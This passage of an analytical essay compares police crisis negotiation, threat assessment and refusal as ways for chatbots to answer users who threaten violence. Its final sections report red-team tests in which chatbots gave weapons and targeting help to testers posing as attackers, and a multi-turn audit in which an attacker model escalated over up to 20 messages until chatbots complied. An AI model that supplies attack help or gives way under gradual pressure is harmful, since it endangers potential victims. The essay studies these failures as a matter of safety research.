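But negotiators are sometimes more direct. In 2001 Matt Hickey, a New York detective, had decided to end his life. He phoned a school friend's father to apologise for the death of the friend's younger brother years before, for which Hickey blamed himself. The father, who served on a neighbouring county's hostage team, heard the apology as a goodbye. He asked outright whether Hickey was going to hurt himself, then drove over and fetched him. Hickey later became a negotiator and told the story to Conlon.

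Experienced negotiators pay most attention to naming emotions and asking open questions, the two skills that show what the person feels and why. Poorboy and Quinby read the notes of 63 expert judges at a 2023 competition where 22 teams negotiated with actors. The judges commented on naming emotions 35 times, on open questions 27 times, and on minimal encouragers five times. Even for these competing teams, 20 of the judges' 45 general comments on active listening were about how to do it better.

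### Empathy, rapport, influence, change

*Empathy* here means understanding the person's situation, feelings and motives. The person should feel that somebody understands what is going on and doesn't condemn them for it. Negotiators can do this without approving of anything, but they have to respond to what the person is actually talking about.

Wells, a British crisis negotiator, illustrates this with the first emergency call from the gunman at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. The caller announced the shootings and his allegiance to Islamic State. The dispatcher asked for his name, asked again, then asked where he was, and he hung up. Wells thinks the caller was cooperating at first, because he wanted someone to recognise who he believed himself to be, and that the series of factual questions shut him down. This criticism is a little harsh on the dispatcher, who had to find out where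 people were dying. New York negotiators also ask for a name in their first few sentences, but they do so to learn what to call the person, and a question asked for that reason is easier to answer.

*Rapport*, or trust in the negotiator, grows out of small courtesies. *Negotiating with the Unknown* (Volpe, Cambria and colleagues, 2007), co-written by two former commanders of the New York team, describes a man who insisted that the negotiator call him Superman. The negotiator did, and when the man later said his name was Jack, the negotiator asked whether he could call him that. The commanders think it was right that nobody had mentioned a weapon by then.

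Rapport can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with technique. In 1978 a Polish-speaking man held four people in the World Trade Center with a canister that he said was a bomb. Police put on a detective who spoke Russian and Ukrainian, and the man was so insulted that he threw the phone away. (The canister held four loaves of bread.)

Negotiators judge their rapport with a person by changes in how the person talks. Fuselier told them to listen for longer conversations, less mention of violence, and slower, lower speech. The LAPD also counts a willingness to discuss personal matters as a sign of rapport.

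The negotiator begins to solve problems only at the *influence* stage, when the person is willing to consider suggestions. Someone in crisis typically believes there are no options left, so much of the work is finding some. In what Wells calls a reality check, he might tell a cornered burglar that he'll have to come out eventually and ask what is stopping him. The burglar usually answers with a condition the negotiator can help meet, such as not being beaten by the arresting officers.

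*Behavioural change* is the outcome, such as the man putting the gun down, letting someone go or opening the door. The person in crisis has to take this step, and negotiators prefer it to feel like that person's own decision. In the case of the brother and the house, the change might be as small as agreeing to stay home tonight.

Vecchi and colleagues hold that people go through the steps in order and keep each one as they move to the next. On this view, the typical beginner's error is to start at the fourth step, with "put the gun down", before the person has any reason to listen. Later versions of the stairway continue active listening throughout the conversation and add trust as a separate step. Negotiators do skip steps, though. CREST's *Traditional Crisis Negotiation Models* describes a survey of 84 negotiators in which 78 per cent had seen someone change course early, without going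 through every step.

### Why negotiators play for time

Schlossberg explained the basic idea in a recording that Kaste (2022) played on American public radio. A robber gets caught in the act and panics. If the police let the panic pass, he may realise that he has choices besides escaping and killing the hostage.

Fuselier's FBI guide expands this into nine reasons why delay helps. Three of them apply only to sieges: the hostage taker gets hungry and tired, hostages and captor begin to bond, and the hostages get more chances to escape, as they did in Brooklyn. The other six would also apply to a man alone in his flat with a grievance:

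- His anxiety tends to fall.
- He begins to think more rationally and less emotionally.
- Rapport with the negotiator has time to develop.
- The police gather information and make better decisions.
- His demands and expectations may shrink.
- The incident may simply fade out.

Anxiety and reasoning matter most for a threat like the one against the brother. Much of the danger is that the threat is for "tonight." If the man is still talking at two in the morning, he hasn't gone, and he may be too tired or too sober to go. Negotiators find that the early part of an incident is the most dangerous. Conlon writes that violence in a standoff tends to happen within the first hour, and that time is "mostly" on the negotiator's side.

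The exceptions can be terrible. In 1988 a mentally ill man in a Manhattan tower block, holding his two children hostage with a shotgun, shot 14 police officers and then killed the children and himself. Fuselier warned that a hostage taker who injures or kills someone during negotiations will probably do it again, and advised police to consider an assault in that case. So even advocates of patience set a limit, which depends on what the person does, because shouting and threats alone are normal.

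Delay also makes police officers tired and bored. They stop taking cover properly and may push for a needless assault just to end the standoff. A chatbot doesn't get bored, but long conversations may affect it in a similar way. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards weaken as conversations get longer.

### Deadlines, refusals and small trades

Negotiators avoid ultimatums because a threat with a deadline leaves the person two choices, to submit or to fight, when they are least able to choose well. It also forces the police either to act at the deadline, which ends the negotiation, or to do nothing, which makes their next warning less credible.

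When the other side sets the deadline, the negotiator tries not to acknowledge it. Fuselier advised against asking "How long do we have?" because the question confirms that there is a deadline. If a gunman demands half a million dollars and a car in 30 minutes, the negotiator restates this as a request for some money and transport as soon as possible. If he wants the car by two o'clock, then at four minutes to two the negotiator brings up his earlier request for food and asks how he'd like it delivered, hoping the deadline will pass while they talk.

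Keeping the person talking works only if they would rather not carry out the threat, which negotiators believe is usually the case. In the conditional threat from earlier, "If she takes the kids on Friday, she'll regret it", Friday is the deadline. A negotiator would ask about the children and, at least at first, wouldn't argue about Friday or ask what will happen then.

Negotiators also avoid a flat no. Fuselier suggested saying "I'll try to get my boss to go along with this", warning that it will be hard, and later apologizing that the boss said no. The LAPD teaches a "soft sell", in which the negotiator mentions the laws and policies that stand in the way well before having to refuse.

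When the police give something, they ask for something back, however small. Fuselier knew of cases in which a hostage taker released someone for a single cigarette. *Understanding the Communication Dynamics Inherent to Police Hostage and Crisis Negotiation* (Grubb, 2021) describes a related tactic of granting a trivial request early on. The person learns that talking gets results, and feels slightly in debt. But the police shouldn't offer things unasked. The LAPD lists "Can I get you anything?" among the negotiator's "felonies", since the question invites demands that the police may have to refuse.

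Negotiators also set limits. *Crisis Intervention for Law Enforcement Negotiators* (Regini, 2004) lists setting boundaries alongside empathy as a crisis intervention skill. Fuselier told officers to insist that a man pointing a gun at them put it down before they talk to him face to face. The negotiator is saying what they will and won't do, and the man can accept that without losing anything.

The difference between a boundary and an ultimatum applies fairly directly to chatbots. A chatbot can set a boundary by saying, "I won't help you find out where he lives, but tell me what he did." Saying "If you mention hurting him again, I'll end this chat" is an ultimatum, and a poor one, because it penalises the user for saying what somebody needs to hear.

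### Who stands behind the negotiator

The person in crisis hears one calm voice, but a large operation supports the negotiator, and negotiators say openly that their patience depends on it. Because the scene is contained, an extra hour of talk puts few others at risk. Volpe and colleagues remark that every hostage taker comes out in the end, "one way or another", and in New York a tactical team with shields and shotguns backs up every negotiation.

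Negotiators work in teams. In *Police Hostage and Crisis Negotiation Training*, Grubb (2023) describes the usual roles. The primary negotiator does the talking, while the secondary negotiator listens, keeps a record, suggests lines and acts as a sounding board. Larger teams add a psychologist, who stays off the phone to remain objective, and a leader who deals with the commanders. The New York coordinator spends much of each incident holding off senior officers who want the street reopened.

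The negotiator doesn't decide what the police will do. *Crisis Negotiations Teams*, a section of the Los Angeles County Sheriff's manual, reserves decisions about hostages, suspects and tactics for the incident commander and lets the negotiators choose how to talk. This protects judgement, because someone who has spent six hours building a relationship may not be the best person to decide that it has failed. It also helps the conversation, because a negotiator who has to ask the commander has an honest reason for delay and isn't held responsible for an unwelcome answer.

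The arrangement fails when the commander and the tactical team undercut the negotiators. The standard example is the siege near Waco, Texas, in 1993. After a botched raid by federal firearms agents, the FBI surrounded the Branch Davidians, a religious sect, for 51 days. Its negotiators got 35 people out, 21 of them children, but the rest of the operation kept punishing the group just after it had cooperated. On 12 March two people left the building, and that night the commander cut off its electricity. On 21 March seven more came out, and that night the FBI blasted music at those inside through loudspeakers. The negotiators objected both times. On 19 April the FBI pumped in tear gas, fires broke out, and more than 70 people died.

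David Koresh, the group's leader, had already broken a promise to come out, so more talk might not have saved everyone. But the people inside the building can't have had much reason to trust the negotiators. Fuselier had warned 12 years earlier that the commander should always tell the negotiating team what the police are about to do, because the negotiator has to keep the person's trust afterwards.

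An AI company could make a similar mistake unintentionally. If ChatGPT coaxes a user to describe what happened at work while a separate system pauses the account, the user will reasonably conclude that the sympathy was a trap.

### Whether negotiators may lie

According to the training material, negotiators should be honest until the police are about to use force. Fuselier wrote that most negotiations had ended in open, honest agreements and that success came more easily when both sides kept to them. He advised against tricks such as drugged food, because the person will probably notice and then trust nothing else. The LAPD tells trainees to promise nothing they can't deliver and never to fake expertise. In research by Grubb and colleagues, honesty was the second most widely confirmed of 12 strategies that English negotiators reported using.

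The same material allows much that a strict person would call deception. Fuselier told negotiators to hide that someone had died in the shooting, in case the hostage taker felt cornered. The LAPD course describes part of its method as "manipulative communication" meant to produce a specific behaviour, and suggests pretending not to understand when the person talks too fast. Grubb reports tactics taught elsewhere, such as giving the illusion of choice by asking, "Do you want to come out now or in five minutes?"

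Fuselier advised negotiators to start conceding the main demands once the police had decided to launch an assault. They might tell the hostage taker that his car is on the way, and the tactical team then attacks while he is celebrating. Volpe and colleagues instead want negotiators to explain what they're going to do and explain again as they do it, partly so that the person needn't fear a surprise attack. The two are hard to reconcile, except that Fuselier's advice is for when the police have given up on talking.

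Almost none of this permission to lie should extend to a chatbot. A negotiator's lie can give a tactical team the few seconds it needs to save a hostage, but a chatbot has no tactical team. A chatbot also talks to millions of people, and if one user publishes a chat in which it lied to keep them calm, others will doubt it when it matters. For these reasons, OpenAI is probably right to forbid its models from deceiving or manipulating users, even to prevent harm, which is a stricter rule than police doctrine.

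However, the habit of explaining what comes next is worth copying, especially when the model or the company hands the conversation over to another person.

### Why relatives usually stay off the phone

Relatives often turn up at a siege and say they could end it if the police let them talk to the man inside. Negotiators are wary of this because his family may have driven him to act, and he may want an audience. Fuselier advised officers to ask why he wants to speak to a particular person, since he may intend to kill himself in front of a former partner, or to kill her.

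Current practice allows negotiators to involve relatives under supervision. The LAPD outline lists family, friends, employers and clergy as possible go-betweens. Under it, negotiators check whether each one is suitable, cooperative and controllable, and whether they are likely to calm or inflame the person. Negotiators also filter the go-between's message.

A chatbot that tells an angry user to "reach out to a family member" does none of this checking. In the invented example, the nearest family member is the brother. A model could first ask who the user trusts and whether that person is involved in the quarrel. OpenAI's trusted contact feature avoids some of the problem because the user chose the contact in a calmer moment, though that choice may be outdated when it's needed.

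### Why a negotiator might want the model to stay

Police negotiators arrive because someone else notices the danger, such as a neighbour who hears a shot or a daughter who gets a frightening call. A person who types a threat to a chatbot may have told nobody else. Company reviewers may read the threat later, but they don't join the conversation, so for the first minutes or hours the user has only the model to talk to.

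Roush says the underlying thought of people in crisis is that they are alone. A model that refuses in one line and closes the chat confirms that belief, and leaves the user as angry as before and still armed if they have a gun. On the negotiators' account, continuing to talk can help and has little downside. The user may calm down, reveal whether they have a gun, and come to trust the model enough to accept a suggestion, such as leaving the gun with a neighbour or calling a crisis line. The New York team assumes there is always a chance of connecting with someone, but accepts that it won't reach everyone.

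The argument holds even if a program isn't very good at what negotiators do. Hickey's friend's father answered, noticed, asked and drove over. A model can attempt the first three, but driving over takes a person. The argument therefore supports talking while help is on its way, or until the user agrees to it, and gives much less support to talking instead of getting help.

A chatbot user who answers a gentle question about a gun may believe that nobody else is listening. Police negotiators don't face this difficulty, because the man behind the door knows that he's talking to the police and that whatever he says will reach the officers outside. Users will disclose more to a model that is better at listening, so it matters more that they know who may read what they write.

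## The case for judging the danger first: how threat assessors work

A threat assessor would be glad that the user was still talking, but not very reassured. Assessors believe that planned violence is usually the end of a process that takes days or months and leaves traces. They therefore care more about what a person has done than about how alarming the words are. Before anyone decides how to talk to a man who types that he's going to kill his brother tonight, an assessor wants to know whether he has a gun and whether he has checked when his brother gets home.

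### Making a threat and posing one

The idea developed at the US Secret Service, which protects the president. According to KUNC's *Fame Through Assassination* (2011), the agency had dealt with four incidents involving would-be assassins that never reached the news, and its leaders wanted to know more about how such people behave. Psychologist Robert Fein and Secret Service agent Bryan Vossekuil set up the Exceptional Case Study Project to find out. They identified 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949, and reconstructed how each had moved from the idea to the attempt.

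Fein and Vossekuil published the results in *Assassination in the United States* (1999). Fewer than one in ten of the 83 had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police, yet the agency spent much of its time on people who wrote threatening letters. The attackers also fitted no profile. *Preventing Assassination*, which summarises the project, describes men and women of varied ages, education and work histories who shared "an understandable and discernible process of thinking and behavior". More than 40 per cent had taken an interest in assassination beforehand.

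Fein and Vossekuil therefore distinguished making a threat from posing one. Someone who writes to the president every month threatening to shoot him may never leave the house, while someone who has written nothing may be standing in the crowd with a gun. They still considered a threat a good reason for the police to look into a person, but the police had to judge the danger by what that person was doing.

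A classifier that looks for violent language will mostly find people who make threats. It may miss a polite user who asks when a particular judge leaves the courthouse, because nothing in the question sounds angry.

### From grievance to attack

Assessors often picture the process as a pathway. The best-known version, by the threat-management specialists Frederick Calhoun and Stephen Weston (2003), has six steps. In the invented case of the brother and the house, they might look like this:

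1. *Grievance.* The man believes that his brother cheated him.
2. *Violent idea.* He comes to think that killing his brother would settle it.
3. *Research and planning.* He finds out which nights his brother is alone.
4. *Preparation.* He buys ammunition.
5. *Breach.* He drives to the house and tries the back door.
6. *Attack.*

Most people with a grievance never reach the second step, and those who do can stop, go back or skip a step. His message to the chatbot shows the first two steps, but not whether he has taken any of the others.

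The FBI report *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018) gives some idea of the timing. It covers 63 active shooters who killed or tried to kill others with a gun in a public place between 2000 and 2013. The sample came from a larger set of 160 incidents and was limited to attackers whose police files held enough about their lives. Two researchers coded each file separately, and a third reviewed the disagreements with them.

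They found a grievance in 50 of the 63 cases, usually about a relationship or a job. Ideology or hatred of a group was the main grievance in under 7 per cent. Of the attackers whose planning they could date, 77 per cent had planned for a week or longer. Of those whose preparation they could date, 46 per cent had spent a week or longer getting weapons and equipment. So there was often time for somebody to notice. But 35 per cent already owned a gun and didn't seem to have got it for the attack, so an assessor could wait in vain for a suspicious purchase.

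For 22 of the 50 attackers with a grievance, an event such as losing a job, a court case or a partner came shortly before the attack. Silver and colleagues think these events affected the timing of the attack more than the decision to attack. In the threat "If she takes the kids on Friday, she'll regret it", her taking the kids could be such an event, so an assessor would care about the date even if the speaker never mentioned it again.

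### Eight warning behaviours

The pathway describes the whole process but not the signs an assessor should look for this week. In 2012, the forensic psychologist Reid Meloy and his colleagues proposed eight "warning behaviours" as signs that the risk of a planned attack is rising. The definitions below follow theirs, and the last column adds how each behaviour might appear to a chatbot.

| Warning behaviour | What it means | What a chat might show |
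| --- | --- | --- |
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack | The user asks what time a named person finishes work |
| Fixation | Intense preoccupation with a person or cause | Every conversation comes back to the same ex-girlfriend |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a soldier, or as the successor to earlier attackers | The user writes about a past attacker as a hero |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the plan, that tests whether the person can do it | Nothing, unless the user mentions it |
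| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity related to the target | Messages about the target go from weekly to hourly |
| Leakage | Telling a third party of an intent to harm a target | "I'm going to kill my brother" |
| Last resort | Growing desperation that seems to leave no alternative to violence | "Last chance" and "I'm done", possibly |
| Direct threat | Telling the target | Very little, unless the user asks for help writing the threat or the target is the AI company |

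Some warning signs look harmless on their own. According to guidance from Virginia DCJS, the state's criminal justice agency, an energy burst can consist of fairly innocuous activities, usually in the days or weeks before an attack. A reviewer who reads one message at a time won't see the burst.

Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026), in *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, tested the list on 257 adults in the United States and Canada who said they had threatened someone with violence between 2015 and 2020. Of these, 133 said they had gone on to commit or attempt violence. This proportion shouldn't be taken as the usual rate, since the participants were volunteers in a paid online survey. Those 133 reported an average of 5.3 of the eight behaviours, and the others reported 2.1.

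In the study, 68 per cent of the violent group had researched, planned or prepared an attack, against 19 per cent of the rest. Leakage occurred in 61 per cent of the violent group and 14 per cent of the rest. The rates of direct threats were much closer, at 84 and 73 per cent, though everyone in the sample had made a threat of some kind. When the researchers analysed all eight behaviours together, the strongest predictors were pathway behaviour, energy burst and novel aggression, each associated with roughly three to four times the odds of violence.

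The figures support the assessors' view that actions matter more than threats, but the survey is a weak test of it. People who remember hitting someone may also remember more of what led up to it. The survey counted shoving and spitting as violence, along with attempted murder, and the researchers didn't record how serious each act was. People who were never violent still reported two warning behaviours each, so one or two signs aren't enough to judge someone dangerous.

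### Leakage

Assessors pay close attention to leakage because it may be the only part of a plan that anyone else hears about. The FBI studied 63 active shooters and found that 56 per cent had leaked an intention to commit violence, including seven of the eight who were under 18. One told a petrol station clerk about killing "a family". No bystander reported leakage to the police, although some did report other worrying behaviour.

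The FBI's definition of leakage covers hints as well as plain statements, and includes private writing such as a journal. By that definition, the Lee County woman's messages were leakage even if she thought of Claude as a diary. It is harder to know whether telling a chatbot means the same as telling a colleague, because the FBI's cases end in 2013, before ChatGPT existed.

In *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, Peterson, Erickson and colleagues (2021) studied 170 people who carried out public shootings that killed at least four people between 1966 and 2019. Using diaries, court records, press reports and other public sources, they found that 79 (46.5 per cent) had leaked their intent to do harm. Most did so in person, often to a colleague, wife or girlfriend, and only ten online. More than half of the 79 spoke of violence in general, without mentioning a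 shooting.

Peterson and colleagues wanted to know why attackers leak. Attackers who had previously been in counselling had seven times the odds of leaking, and those who had been suicidal before the attack had nearly four times the odds. Measures of fame-seeking, such as an interest in past mass shootings, had no reliable link to leaking once the researchers allowed for other factors. They concluded that leakage is best understood as a cry for help, and that punishing it may discourage others from speaking.

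This is plausible, but the "seven times" estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from two to 25. The researchers also counted a mental health history as absent when they found no evidence of it, so the best-documented attackers would tend to show both counselling and leakage. Still, if the researchers are right, assessors and negotiators have the same reason to want a chatbot to respond to a leaked threat with interest.

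### Transient and substantive threats

Schools can't open a full investigation every time a child says "I'll kill you" in the lunch queue. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, wrote guidelines to help them sort such threats. A *transient* threat is a joke or an expression of anger, made with no lasting intention to hurt anyone. The school can usually resolve it with an explanation and an apology. A *substantive* threat involves a lasting intention to hurt someone. Signs include a specific plan, repetition over time, a weapon, or an attempt to recruit others.

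Under the guidelines, the school team talks to the pupil and to witnesses before deciding whether a threat is substantive, and treats it as substantive if in doubt. For a substantive threat, the school takes steps to protect the intended victim. If the threat is to kill or cause serious injury, the school also brings in the police and a mental health professional, and writes a safety plan.

Under Cornell's guidelines, someone would ask the Volusia County pupil what the message about killing a friend meant, and then ask the friend. If they had been squabbling over a pencil case and both were embarrassed, the matter would end there. A chatbot can ask only the pupil, who has good reason to call it a joke. It can't see whether the pupil apologizes or find out next week whether the quarrel is over.

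Peterson and colleagues worry that sorting threats in this way is too narrow, because many mass shooters had leaked only something vague. A boy who says everyone will be sorry one day hasn't made a threat specific enough to sort, but he may still need someone to talk to him.

### What looking back at attackers can and can't show

The newest Secret Service study came out on 21 October 2026 and covers 50 workplace attackers from 2016 to 2020. They are a subset of the attackers in *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), the agency's study of 173 attacks. According to ABC News' *What perpetrators of workplace violence have in common* (2026), nearly three-quarters had behaved in ways that worried people. About 53 per cent had a history of domestic violence, about two-thirds had faced criminal charges, and nearly all had been under stress.

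These figures shouldn't be used as a checklist, because every study of this kind starts with people who attacked. The Secret Service can report how many attackers had been under stress, but it can't use that figure to work out how many stressed employees will attack someone, and almost none will. The FBI researchers insisted that their findings were not a checklist and had no predictive value, because they had made almost no comparisons with people who didn't attack.

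Mental illness, one of the few comparisons they did make, shows why this matters. They could confirm a diagnosis for 25 per cent of the shooters, while about 46 per cent of American adults meet the criteria for a mental illness at some point in their lives. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since many people who meet the criteria never get a diagnosis, but they don't support the idea that a diagnosis identifies a future shooter.

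Warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. After a shooting, detectives ask everyone who knew the attacker what they noticed, and they record even an argument with a supervisor that nobody had thought about for a year. The way researchers choose cases can also make warning signs look more common than they are. Schildkraut, Greene-Colozzi and Martaindale (2026), in *Introducing Sharing Information to Stop Mass Shootings (SISMS)*, describe a database of 175 mass shooters that so far includes only cases with documented warning signs, and they caution against using it as evidence of how common such signs are.

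Some findings may also become outdated. KUNC's account of the original Secret Service project stressed the desire for fame. In Ontic's *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, Meloy recounts that he and Molly Amman, an FBI agent, repeated the study with 58 people who attacked public figures in those years and found almost no sign of that desire.

Studies of attackers can disprove some beliefs even without a comparison group. If most attackers never threatened their targets, then it is false that a dangerous person will make a threat first. The same goes for the belief that attackers simply snap. Research on stopped plots helps a little with the lack of a comparison group. *New Secret Service Report Analyzes Averted Attacks* announced the U.S. Secret Service's first study of such plots, which looked at schools. But only studies that follow people after they make a threat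 can show how many carry it out.

### Structured judgement, teams and records

Because no sign is decisive, assessors use a method called structured professional judgement. They work through a set list of factors that research has linked to violence, note the evidence for each, and consider how the factors fit together in this particular person. The list keeps one frightening remark from taking up all their attention. But assessors don't just count how many factors are present, since a single fact, such as a loaded gun in the car, can outweigh everything else. They then judge how serious and urgent the risk is and plan how to reduce it.

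Assessors can choose from several such lists, including ones for general violence, workplaces and stalking. Almond and colleagues recommend using them alongside the warning behaviours, because drug use or an untreated mental illness may change what those behaviours mean. They also want assessors to interview the person and those who see them regularly, and to look at police reports.

Assessors work in teams partly because no one person sees enough. In the FBI study, people from an average of three different groups had noticed something worrying about each shooter. Partners noticed in 13 of the 15 cases where the shooter had a partner, and colleagues noticed in 40 per cent of all cases. Often, people who were worried spoke only to the future shooter. In 54 per cent of cases, at least one person who noticed did nothing.

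Assessors need outside information because the person may lie, exaggerate or leave things out. A call to the Florida analyst's ex-girlfriend would have revealed the harassment even if he never mentioned it to ChatGPT. OpenAI's "structured criteria" for investigators may resemble an assessor's list, but nothing in its published process suggests that anyone interviews the people around the user.

### What a chat shows and what to ask

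*Incipient aggression in psychiatric or forensic settings* (2025) reviews the physical cues that someone is about to attack, such as a fixed stare, a change of posture or stepping too close, but none of these comes through in text. A chatbot also can't look up a restraining order or hear from a frightened partner. In the FBI study, others had noticed worrying behaviour online in only 16 per cent of cases, although people now spend much more of their lives there.

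A chatbot may see evidence of planning earlier than an assessor would. Planning happens mostly in a person's head, and the FBI often learned of it only afterwards, from journals and hard drives. A chatbot may read the equivalent of the journal as the person writes it. It may also witness pathway behaviour directly, because asking it to find someone's address is itself research. The model should treat such a request as stronger evidence of danger than an angry message, and should refuse it.

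For the rest, somebody would have to ask. In the case of the brother, an assessor would want answers to roughly these questions:

- What happened, and how long has he been thinking about killing his brother?
- Has he done anything about it, such as watching the house or working out when his brother is alone?
- Does he have a gun, or could he get one tonight?
- Who else has he told, and how did they react?
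- Has he hurt anyone before, including a partner?
- Is he thinking of killing himself? (Nearly half of the FBI's shooters had thought about suicide or attempted it.)
- What has stopped him so far, and what might change that?

The last question matters because assessors also look for things that hold a person back. If a man says he couldn't do it to his niece, the model can talk with him about that. How to fit such questions into a conversation is a separate problem, but the model shouldn't just read them out in order.

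### Where assessment and negotiation conflict

Negotiators would expect that list to end the conversation, as Wells thinks the dispatcher's questions did in the Pulse call. In a chat, there is no kind voice to soften the questions, and a user who feels interrogated can close the app, leaving an assessor with less information than before.

The two approaches do conflict, but less than they seem to. Any negotiator might ask an open question like "What happened with the house?", and the answer would tell an assessor about the grievance. It is harder to get to the gun with open questions, and if the threat is for tonight, there may not be time to wait for him to bring it up. Negotiators can also be blunt, as the father of Hickey's friend was.

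Threat assessors and negotiators disagree more deeply about calm, which negotiators take as a sign that the conversation is working. Negotiators are probably right about a man in a rage. But someone who has planned an attack for weeks may have been calm from the start, or may become calmer once he has decided. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* describes how the man who attacked the Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 posted less online in the preceding week and nothing the day before. He revealed his intention about a minute before he went in. A chatbot that judged danger by counting angry messages would have wrongly rated him as less dangerous as the attack approached.

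The two professions also view delay differently. A man surrounded by police can do little to prepare during an extra hour of talk, but a chatbot's user can go out and buy what he needs for an attack. In more than half of the FBI cases where the researchers knew the timing, the shooter needed a week or less to prepare, so if a user agrees to wait until the weekend, the delay may help him as much as it helps the intended victim.

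The two professions disagree partly because they have studied different people. The FBI researchers left out fights that escalated into shootings, and Almond and colleagues note that threat assessment applies only to planned violence. Police negotiators mostly deal with unplanned crises, many of them at home. A chatbot encounters both kinds of case and may not be able to tell from one message which it is dealing with. The Lee County woman's 5:10 message reads like a crisis, but an assessor would want to know what she did in the twenty hours before she mentioned a new gun.

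## The case for refusing and ending the conversation

Some people think the chatbot should refuse, perhaps give the number of a crisis line, and end the conversation, because continuing could make things worse. The chatbot might tell the user something useful for an attack, go along with an obsession, or respond sympathetically to a violent plan. Negotiators and threat assessors both want the user to keep typing, but they assume the listener won't make things worse. That assumption is reasonable for a trained officer but much less safe for a chatbot.

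### What a chatbot can add to a plan

The most obvious danger of continuing the conversation is that the chatbot may give the person information that helps them carry out an attack. A reporter for Mother Jones (2026) chatted with ChatGPT for about 20 minutes while pretending to plan a mass shooting. ChatGPT gave extensive advice on weapons and tactics and a lot of encouragement. It continued even after the reporter mentioned choosing the same weapon as the Uvalde school shooter and asked about livestreaming. It eventually stopped cooperating, but only after the reporter had the advice.

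The reporter never told ChatGPT about any intention to kill, so a chatbot that ended conversations only when users made threats would have continued this one. In assessors' terms, the reporter was acting like someone who poses a threat without making one. The decision to end a conversation therefore has to depend on what users ask for as well as what they threaten.

The second danger is that a chatbot feeds a fixation. A friend would eventually get tired of hearing about the same ex-girlfriend every night and might say so, but a chatbot can discuss her for as long as the user likes. Some chatbots will also play the part of an earlier attacker. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, thousands of people have talked to chatbots modelled on real murderers and school shooters. Some of these are on Character.AI, a service where users create characters for others to chat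 with. In 2024, Futurism reported some of the school-shooter characters to Character.AI, which deleted them, but a quick search in March 2026 turned up many more.

Assessors would worry about these characters because one of their eight warning behaviours is seeing oneself as the successor to an earlier attacker. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, is concerned that a chatbot could radicalise lonely people, including children, without a human recruiter. GNET also discusses this concern but considers such cases rare. Varga (2026), in *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, argues that officials who watch extremists' online channels may need to treat AI itself as a place where people radicalise.

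The third danger is that sympathy can sound like approval. A negotiator who tells a man he sounds furious is trying to get him to put the gun down, and has colleagues listening for mistakes. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and the man with the brother might take "your anger makes sense" as approval of his plan. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy cites a study by Chu and colleagues of roughly 17,000 companion-chatbot conversations that users had shared. The chatbots played along with the great majority of sexual or violent messages instead of calming things down. People may be more likely to share unusual chats, so the sample probably doesn't represent ordinary use.

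Another argument for stopping is that wrongly continuing a chat can do more harm than wrongly ending it. Someone who was only venting will be annoyed and open another chat, but if the chatbot keeps talking with someone who means it, people may die. This is a good argument as long as ending the chat makes the attack less likely.

### Ten chatbots and a pretend attacker

The best-known evidence for refusing and ending the conversation is a joint test by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, published on 11 March 2026. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten chatbots on 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios were set in the United States and the European Union and included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue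 bombings.

In each scenario, the supposed boy first showed an interest in violence, then asked about places to target and weapons to use. A chatbot "assisted" if it gave practical help with those requests. The researchers separately assessed whether it discouraged the attack, since a chatbot can decline to recommend a rifle without objecting to the shooting.

The ten chatbots gave 720 responses in the test and assisted in about three-quarters of them. The "eight in ten" in many headlines counts the chatbots that regularly helped, which were all except Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI. Those two refused most of the time, but only Claude reliably discouraged the attacker. ChatGPT assisted in 61 per cent of cases, according to Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*, and it occasionally discouraged the user. DeepSeek also occasionally discouraged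 users, but it ended one conversation about long-range rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

Character.AI was the only chatbot that explicitly encouraged the user to be violent, which it did in seven cases. Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, a blog post that copies CCDH's summary, gives two examples. Character.AI suggested using a gun on the leader of a health insurance company and physically assaulting a politician the user disliked.

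OpenAI objected to the method, and there are fair grounds for that. Much of what the researchers asked for can be found with a search engine, so a chatbot that "assisted" may have added little to what a real attacker could find alone. Gizmodo thought the findings looked limited in scope and statistical rigour. But the users had shown an interest in violence earlier in the same conversation. A shop assistant who had heard that would be wrong to help them choose a rifle, even if they could have bought one next door.

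CCDH's chief concluded that chatbots should respond to such requests with "immediate and total refusal" (Desmarais, 2026, *Eight in 10 popular AI chatbots would help teenagers plan violent attacks*). The test supports this for requests about targets and weapons, but it doesn't show that the chatbot should then stop talking to the boy.

### Twenty rounds of persuasion

CCDH's users were fairly open about their interest in violence. Researchers at McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy gave chatbots a harder test in May and June 2026. In each run, an AI model played a determined user who began with a harmless topic and worked towards a harmful request over as many as 20 messages. A second model scored every reply, and a run counted as a success for the attacker if the chatbot complied fully, with a convincing and specific answer.

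The attacker succeeded in 145 of 420 runs (35 per cent). The researchers tested three of the four products both in the version that software developers connect to and in the app or website that the public uses.

| Product | Developer version | Public version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | Not available | 5% |

(The 7 per cent for Claude combines the separate rates for English and French.)

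These rates cover six kinds of harm, including fake intimate images, bullying of children, self-harm and hatred, so they don't measure how often the chatbots help with violence. Only one of the audit's ten target requests was for guidance on attacking a public venue such as a school, and three more concerned terrorism. All four successes against Claude's public version were about fake intimate images. The audit also used fairly small models for some products, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones.

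The audit is still useful here because it shows that ChatGPT and Gemini often refused at first and complied later. Each extra message to them gave the attacker another chance. Ending the conversation after a few attempts would have prevented some of those failures.

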